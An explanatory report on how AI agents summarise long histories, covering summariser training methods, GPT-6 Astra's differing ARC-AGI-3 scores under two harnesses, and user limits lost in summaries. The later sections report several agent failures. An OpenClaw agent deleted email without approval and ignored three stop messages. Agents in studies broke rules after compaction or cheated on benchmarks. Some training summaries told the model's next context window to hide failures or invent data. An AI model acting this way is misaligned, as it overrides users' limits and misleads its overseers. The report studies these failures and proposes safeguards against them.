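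RECAP samples what the agent does after reading the summary and checks whether the full-history agent would have done the same. Delta-KL does the reverse, sampling what the solver does with the full text and checking whether the summary still makes that likely. It scores all candidate summaries on the same eight continuations, so differences in score come from the summaries rather than from chance in the later work.

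A plain average of Δ had a flaw. It favoured copying the last stretch of reasoning, because the next few sentences depend mostly on the latest text. Cao and Xie therefore give more weight to tokens that such a copy predicts badly:

$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \min(\Delta_i(s),\, 0)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max\big(0,\, -\Delta_i(s^{\text{tail}})\big)$$

s^tail is a verbatim copy of the last 640 tokens. The reward averages this over the continuations and subtracts a penalty if the summary hits its length limit. RECAP has no such weighting, but it measures a whole segment, which covers more than the next thousand tokens.

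The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter solver with a budget of 32,000 tokens. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and the other three tasks are logic, box-pushing and number-grid puzzles.

| Task | One unbroken trace | Untrained summariser | Delta-KL summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| Zebra | 48.1% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
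| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

On AIME, most of the gain comes simply from shortening the context, and training the summariser adds about 1.6 points. That advantage faded as the token limit grew, and at 128,000 tokens the trained and untrained summarisers performed equally well across all the mathematics problems. On Futoshiki, the untrained summariser did serious harm, which training mostly repaired. With training, the share of extracted facts that survived in the summary rose from 33% to 57%.

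These gains came without teaching the solver to use summaries, which seems to conflict with RECAP's ablation. A difference in set-up may explain this. Cao and Xie have the summariser write in the first person, imitating the solver's style, and insert the result into the solver's unfinished reasoning as though the solver had written it. An agent in RECAP gets a hand-off note from "another agent", a less familiar kind of text. Cao and Xie's eight stored continuations also give a steadier score than RECAP's one.

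An earlier method trained a summariser against a frozen agent that uses tools. In *CoMem*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small memory model when the agent acted from its summary as it would from the full context. Their main aim was speed, and the system ran 1.4 times faster on SWE-bench Verified while keeping most of the accuracy. *REMORY* (2026) adds up to 4,096 learned vectors after an ordinary text summary. Cao and Xie say its training criterion is the same as theirs, but vectors, unlike words, let the training software pass the gradient straight through the memory. However, people can't read what the vectors hold.

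### When the full history is a poor guide

All these methods treat the agent with the full history as the one to imitate. If long contexts themselves make a model worse, a summary that is perfect by this standard would preserve the bad behaviour.

Cao and Xie gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 unrelated multiplications in one prompt. When it worked through them in one unbroken trace, it got 46.9% right overall but under 5% of the last few, which were no harder than the first. Discarding all but the last 256 tokens at regular intervals raised overall accuracy to 74.0%, and using a summariser trained on this task raised it to 82.2%. A teacher reading the whole trace would have been a very poor guide for the later problems.

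Large commercial models show a milder version of this effect. In *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.0% of SWE-bench Verified with its full history and 74.8% when the harness compacted at 18,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 84.4% to 88.8%. The compaction scores are the best of four settings, which biases the comparison in compaction's favor. Across six benchmarks, the effect of compaction ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.6, so keeping the full history wasn't reliably better.

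In other experiments, models clearly did better with their full history. In *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026), untrained models rewrote a short memory at every step of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 58.4% to 40.4%, and only one of the four models held its score. In RECAP's own experiments, the untrained Qwen model did better with a 128,000-token context than with compaction on both benchmarks, so its behavior with the full history was worth imitating there.

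Cao and Xie answer the objection by using imitation only while the context is short. Their summariser learns from the solver's behaviour after 4,096 tokens, before it deteriorates, and the harness then compacts often enough to keep the solver in that range. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss the problem directly, but RECAP limits it in two ways. The teacher's history before each compaction is at most 32,000 tokens, and the task reward can override the teacher, whose weight is only 0.03 or 0.1.

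Some evidence suggests that a weak teacher can help when combined with a task reward. Hoy and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The original model completed only 3.9% of the tasks with its full history, but adding it as a teacher raised the compacting agent's score from 32.8% to 86.7%, above the 81.3% of a model trained with its full history. Their method gives a large weight to tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does and a small weight to the rest, so the teacher's signal mainly encourages tokens rather than discouraging them. However, a 4,096-token input limit handicapped the full-history agent, and the scores are from the best checkpoint on the test tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the compacting agent reached 77.3%, below the 82.8% from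 full-history training.

Other researchers don't use a behavioural teacher. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) judges a compressed context by how well a frozen agent then does the task. This avoids copying a degraded agent, but it requires a way to check the task and brings back some of the difficulty of tracing a result to one summary. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of the old history and rewards a summary if another model can reconstruct them from it. This reward doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so a detail that no later step needs can count as much as one that decides the task.

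RECAP is also limited by context length, because its teacher must read the old history and the whole new segment together. That can come to nearly 64,000 tokens when the agent works in a 32,000-token window. Qwen3.5-4B can hold that much, but if a model compacts at 900,000 tokens of a one-million-token window, its teacher would run out of room early in the next segment. A developer could compact much earlier during training, as Cao and Xie do, but the skill would then have to carry over to far longer histories than the model had practised on.

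## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

Outside testers of a commercial model can only change the harness around it, whereas CompactionRL and RECAP could train the same model in several ways. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses when the model came out at the beginning of September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

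### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. No leading model reached 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

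The score measures how efficiently an agent plays. For each level, it is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the agent needed, squared. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Using fewer actions than the person earns no bonus, and later levels count for more. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 games that anyone can play online.

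Squaring makes moderate differences in play look large. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human figure would score about 63%, which is roughly Astra's lower result. But ARC Prize doesn't report how many levels Astra finished in that harness, so Astra may instead have played some games almost perfectly and got stuck in others.

### Results at six levels of effort

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context-management features. For Astra, these are OpenAI's compaction and a way of preserving the model's private reasoning between requests. The table shows the cost of each run and the scores on the Semi-Private games, which are not among the 25 online.

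| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (thousands) | Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26.1 | $17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37.3 | $18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40.7 | $18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48.1 | $19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38.2 | $21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49.8 | $23.5 |

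The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is smallest at max and largest at low. OpenAI's choice of headline figure matters much less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft launch post, sent to journalists, gave 98.6%. That matches the adapter's score at max effort, while the published figure of 99.9% matches the best of the six scores.

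The adapter runs cost less at every effort level, so a bigger budget can't explain the adapter's lead. ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including the public games, and found that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. The $10,000 limit in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* determines which systems the page displays, not how long they may play.

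### What the Standard harness throws away

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, describes how ARC Prize's official harness handled an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

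That limit is tight for these games. ARC Prize's documentation gives click coordinates from 0 to 63 in each direction, which implies a grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. If the harness sends every frame in full, with one character per cell, about 42 frames fit. ARC Prize reproduces a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. By then the agent would have received about 2.9 million characters of grids and could see only the latest 6%.

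The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and compacts a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Both features run on OpenAI's servers, and ARC Prize can't read the reasoning they preserve, just as outsiders can't read the compaction item in Codex. ARC Prize's post doesn't give the length at which the adapter compacts or the number of compactions in a run. With a limit of 175,000 tokens, which OpenAI used in its July test, a game of 708 frames would need at least 16 compactions. A short game might need none, in which case compaction can't have helped.

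In the bottom row of the table, where effort is set to none, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. If Astra writes no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, so the 61.5-point gain must come from something else. The most likely source is access to the earlier part of the game, either in full or in compacted form. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize doesn't say what the preserved state contains at that setting.

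Astra's Standard score at low effort was 17.5%, half of its score with no reasoning. The loss of reasoning might explain this odd result. A model that doesn't reason privately may put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. At max effort, the model can think long enough to work the game out again on each turn. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, but comparing the length of the notes with no reasoning and at low effort would be an easy check.

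Astra's notes in the Standard harness serve much the same purpose as the progress files in Anthropic's harness. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually dense. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, writing a planned sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, and recorded where the controls were and what it was carrying. The 62.7% score therefore measures how well Astra plays from its own notes and a short stretch of recent history.

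### Did the harness supply the score?

TNW argues that the harness was largely responsible for Astra's 99.9% score. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with max reasoning in the Standard harness, so the software made more difference than the effort setting. In TNW's view, "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, while "the thing on sale is a model". TNW also objects to the comparison that spread after the launch between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. TNW had printed that comparison itself, and it still calls the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous.

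OpenAI had made the opposite case in July. It argued that Sol's low score came mostly from the harness settings, and that a fair test would use the settings from ChatGPT and Codex. There, OpenAI keeps a model's reasoning in the conversation and summarises when the conversation grows too long, and it states that "this is how our models are trained". This statement covers OpenAI's models in general, so it is broader than the one about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it doesn't show whether the reward also trained the summaries.

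To support its argument, OpenAI reran Sol on the 25 public games with both settings on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI describes gains from each setting, but its text gives a score only for the two together.

Putting the July test beside the September one gives a rough crossed comparison, with both models at max effort.

| Model and games | Official or Standard harness | With OpenAI's context features | Gain in points |
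|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Semi-Private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

OpenAI's features alone don't explain Astra's near-perfect score, because Sol had them too and scored 60 points lower. But Astra did not reach that score in the Standard harness. The comparison is rough because the two rows use different games, OpenAI ran Sol in its own version of the harness, and the 100% maximum may have limited Astra's gain.

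ARC Prize's testing policy treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and reports their scores separately. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with that harness. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI.

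Both positions have merit. ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses out of the official results because it didn't want to credit a model for the ingenuity of the people who built its software. That concern was reasonable. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But retained reasoning and compaction aren't specific to any game, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Human players also remember their recent thoughts, so the adapter is the more natural setting for comparing Astra with people.

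OpenAI's launch page is most open to criticism in its comparison with humans. It quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra surpassed the human baseline on 96% of levels and effectively reached human parity. The 96% comes from the adapter at max effort, where Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The baseline was the median player who completed each level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten.

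It is also unclear how neutral a shared interface can be. In July, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features available in Claude's. If it had, the shared harness would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

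### Lost information or unfamiliar conditions

As with any component swap, Astra may have scored lower in the Standard harness because it was missing information, because the conditions were unfamiliar, or both. The lower score would be an effect of training on a particular harness only to the extent that unfamiliar conditions caused it.

CompactionRL's trained model is a clearer example of that effect, because it did worse without compaction even when the window was long enough to hold its whole history. Astra's score fell by at least 36 points, but Astra also lost its earlier reasoning and possibly most of its earlier observations, so its training may have had nothing to do with the drop.

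Results from another company's model suggest that missing information accounts for much of the gap. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report that the model scored 99.95% with it and completed every level. According to TNW, Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Neither harness is Anthropic's own, so to do this well a strong model apparently needs some adequate way to keep track of the game, but not its developer's context features.

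One reason for caution about these results is that the Strands figure is self-reported. If it comes from the public games, the makers of Strands could have adjusted the harness until it worked on them. Another is that both harnesses may do more than preserve memory. Other tools can also help, as when ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize's post gives no score for this set-up and advises readers to treat its results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

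### The runs that would decide it

The most useful experiment would run Astra twice more on the Semi-Private games, once with retained reasoning alone and once with compaction alone. Comparing the results with ARC Prize's existing scores would show how much each feature adds and whether the gain depends on having both. A third run could keep the reasoning and replace OpenAI's compaction with an ordinary prompted summary. If Astra still scored near 99%, trained compaction would explain little of the gain. The adapter runs cost about $20,000 each, so an organisation that has already paid for twelve could easily afford these.

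A second set of runs would use the adapter with other models. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the Semi-Private games would allow a proper version of the loose comparison above. Running a Claude or Gemini model in its own developer's version of the adapter would show whether other companies' models benefit from their developers' features as much as OpenAI's models do.

Nobody appears to have published the single-feature runs by late November 2026. New models have scored very well, though. ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 22 November, lists these scores among others:

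| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

The table doesn't show which harness produced each score, and it evidently mixes the two. GPT-6's 99.95% can only be an adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% is its score in the Standard harness. If the new scores come from each developer's adapter, Google's and Anthropic's context features work about as well on these games as OpenAI's. If they come from the Standard harness, the newest models can manage with notes alone, and the handicap that OpenAI described in July has largely disappeared. ARC Prize promised in September to label every score on its leaderboard with its harness, which would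 show which explanation is correct.

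## User instructions that a summary drops

The scores in the earlier sections measure whether an agent finished its task, but most of them don't measure whether it respected limits that its user set along the way. For example, a user may ask which files to delete and add that nothing should be deleted without approval. If a summary keeps the task but omits that condition, the agent can work competently and still delete files without approval.

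### The deleted email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people connect to their own accounts, had deleted her email without permission. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison quotes her as saying that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

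Yue posted screenshots of the conversation, which show her telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. She finally ran to the computer and killed the processes. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later confirmed that it had trashed and archived hundreds of messages.

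Yue inferred that compaction caused this, but the press accounts don't include the summary, so outsiders can't check whether it omitted her condition. She also wasn't certain of the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand but might have missed something.

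A lost instruction can explain why the agent began the deletions, but not why it continued while Yue was sending messages telling it to stop. Those messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its run, though that is conjecture. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the instruction survived the summary, because her question repeated the instruction and a model may simply agree.

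### Measurements of lost instructions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the case with an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete email, and received nearly the same instruction as Yue's. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. None of the 100 sessions had a deletion before compaction, but 30 had one afterwards.

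The summary kept the user's limit in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions came from 20 random seeds and five wordings of the follow-up message, so there may have been only 20 different summaries.

Restating the limit right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session shown in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, so a restated limit would contradict the summary's wrong description of the task.

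The same researchers inserted 15 different limits into long histories of chat, tool use and web research. The methods they tested kept an average of 17% of the limits after one compaction. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history. The design probably exaggerates the loss, because the chat histories joined about 128 separate conversations and nothing in the later text reflected the inserted limit. Most methods did better on 126 real limits from GitHub issues, but none kept more than 28.6%.

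Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, looked at whether agents then break the rule. Each test states a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, fills the context with other work, and later makes a request that the rule forbids. Seven models never broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never seen it. Where the rule survived the summary, there were no violations in 90 runs. Where it didn't, 38% of 315 runs had one. (Those two groups include runs with planted text meant to push the rule out.)

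Chen also combined different summarisers with different agents. The table shows the percentage of 15 runs that broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that worked from it. GLM-5.1 almost never broke a rule after its own summaries but did so in about half the runs after DeepSeek's or Claude's. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and cutting their limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. Commercial harnesses usually allow longer summaries. Violations rose by 50 points for rules that an organisation had made up for itself, but by 6 points for norms that models already follow, such as not disclosing a private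 key.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on much longer tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task has three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness, OpenCode, replaces the whole history, including the task, with a summary. The prompt for that summary includes a request for constraints that should persist.

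| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

On average, the summary was missing about one rule after the first compaction and two after the tenth, since each new summary builds on the last. The task scores didn't reflect this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have been the original cause.

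Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. An AI judge found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. Requirements about what to build were missing 6.2% of the time, and instructions about what not to do or touch were missing 36.8% of the time. The first section's example assumed that an instruction had a 95% chance of surviving each compaction. If the chance were 63%, as it was for instructions about what not to do or touch, only about one in ten would survive five compactions, under the same crude assumption of independence.

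### Whether these models had trained for compaction

None of these studies compares two versions of a model that differ only in training for compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex is the most likely to have had such training, because it is a successor to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and OpenAI has said that its models in general train with summarised conversations. It kept the fewest rules, but this doesn't show that any such training failed, because OpenCode used its own summarising prompt instead of OpenAI's compaction service. GLM-5.1, the best summariser in Chen's crossed test, came before GLM-5.2, which Z.ai says it trained with CompactionRL.

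Salle and colleagues offer two explanations for why GPT-5.3-Codex is more fragile. Newer models may write better summaries, or models with longer windows may have had more training in continuing after compaction. Their data can't distinguish between the two.

The closest thing to a controlled result comes from CompactionRL, where training slightly raised the grade for keeping the task's requirements. But those were coding requirements, and the tests that supplied the reward could at least partly check them.

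### Why a task reward may not protect a limit

A shared reward makes a model more likely to include details in its summaries that lead to success, but not details that make no difference to the result. Suppose the user in the tax-rate example also says not to change anything in an archive folder, and the tests check only the tax rate. If four of eight summaries include that instruction and all eight attempts pass, every attempt gets the same score, so training doesn't favour the summaries that kept the instruction.

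A length penalty like Cursor's can make this worse if it counts summary tokens, because leaving the limit out then has a small advantage. It can also get worse if breaking the limit makes the task easier. If changing the archive is a shortcut that lets three of the four unrestricted attempts pass, while only one of the four restricted attempts does, the totals in the earlier example reverse. Training then makes the model less likely to write summaries that state the limit.

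Nobody has directly tested this argument about incentives. It fits the pattern in the Claude Code sessions, since instructions about what to build affect the result more visibly than instructions about what to leave alone. But the open models in Wang's study also lost limits, with only a prompt to guide their summaries, so the reward isn't needed to explain the loss and may only fail to correct it. Training could also have a broader effect than the argument allows, because a model that learns to copy tested requirements carefully might copy untested ones just as carefully.

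RECAP's comparison with the full-history agent would penalise a missing limit, but only if the limit affected the agent's actions before the next compaction.

### Repeating the user's words

A harness can avoid the problem by keeping the user's message and not relying on the summary. Systems differ in what they keep.

| System | What stays word for word |
|---|---|
| SUPO and RECAP | The original task |
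| Codex, DeepSeek Harness, OpenClaw, Hermes Agent | A fixed opening part of the context |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | System messages |
| OpenCode, in Salle's tests | The system prompt, but not the user's task |
| AutoGen's buffered context | Only the most recent messages |

The second row comes from *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, and the rows for Microsoft's framework and AutoGen, also from Microsoft, come from Chen. The fixed part presumably holds standing instructions and tool definitions, which would explain how OpenClaw could preserve it and still lose something Yue typed in the chat. In Chen's tests, violations didn't rise when the rule was in a preserved system message, but they rose by 50 points when it was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry.

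The result for memory entries matters because OpenClaw responded to Yue by writing her rule into MEMORY.md. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, text there effectively survives compaction. That is true if the harness reloads the file afterwards, but an entry that it loaded once and then summarised can be lost as easily as any other text.

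Limits often arrive halfway through a conversation, so keeping the first message isn't enough. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list every limit and attach the list to each summary. This kept more than 90% of limits. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the limit rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. Chen's version copies the rule back after every compaction, which uses about 47 tokens. It eliminated violations in the main tests, and agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. As Wang and colleagues describe it, their list gains new limits but never drops old ones, so if a user later says "go ahead", the context could contain two conflicting instructions.

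Repetition also works less well when the summary contains a false permission. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied three small open models on simulated office and coding tasks with an exact record of what the agent was allowed to do. Up to 1.3% of summaries included a false claim of approval. In one case a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary included only the approval. Replacing such claims with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data. In a separate test with a planted false approval, adding the correct permissions to the summary only reduced unauthorised actions from 53 to 42 in 142 runs.

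### Enforcing the limit in software

A bad summary can't make an agent delete email if the agent has no tool for it, or if the tool waits for the user to click a button. OpenAI's automatic compaction helps here because its tool settings don't depend on the summary. OpenClaw apparently has a similar control for stopping, since readers told Yue that a plain "stop" is hard-coded, but her messages used other words.

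Software could also have enforced one of the ProgramBench rules. One kind of cheating that Salle and colleagues describe is downloading the original source code, which would be impossible on a machine without internet access, whatever the summary contained.

Permissions enforced by software are the most reliable protection, but they only cover limits that someone has written as permissions. Deleting, sending and spending are easy to block. A request to keep the existing style, or to leave a section alone unless it is clearly wrong, requires judgement about each action. Software that asks for approval too often also defeats the purpose of an agent meant to work alone for hours.

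### Penalising violations in training

Training can teach a model to keep a user's limit in its summaries if breaking the limit lowers the reward. In the archive example, suppose all eight attempts fix the tax rate, but three of the four whose summaries don't mention the archive change it, which now counts as failure. The relative scores then add up to about +3 for the summaries that keep the limit and −3 for those that omit it. The penalty has this effect only if the task gives the agent a reason to break the limit. If no attempt changes the archive, all the summaries again score the same.

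OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to leave a simulated user's edits alone, but it hasn't said whether those tasks included compactions between the user's edit and the point where the model had an incentive to undo it.

OpenAI's experience with harmful summaries is more direct evidence that grading can change what a model writes. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries in one training run of an unreleased model that resembled jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to break its rules. Chu describes another OpenAI report, on summaries that contained instructions for the next context window to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI's checks flagged 2.15% of training summaries for one model and 0.27% for another, and the company says that better alignment grading lowered the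 rate in later runs.

A grader can spot a harmful instruction by reading the summary alone, but to notice that a user's limit is missing, it has to compare the summary with the earlier conversation. Training software could run this check because it has that conversation. The published accounts of SUPO, CompactionRL and RECAP don't describe such a check, or tasks that state a limit early, force a compaction and then tempt the agent to break the limit. Chen's tests already have that structure, so a developer could adapt them for training and hold back some kinds of rule to see whether what the agent learns carries over to them.
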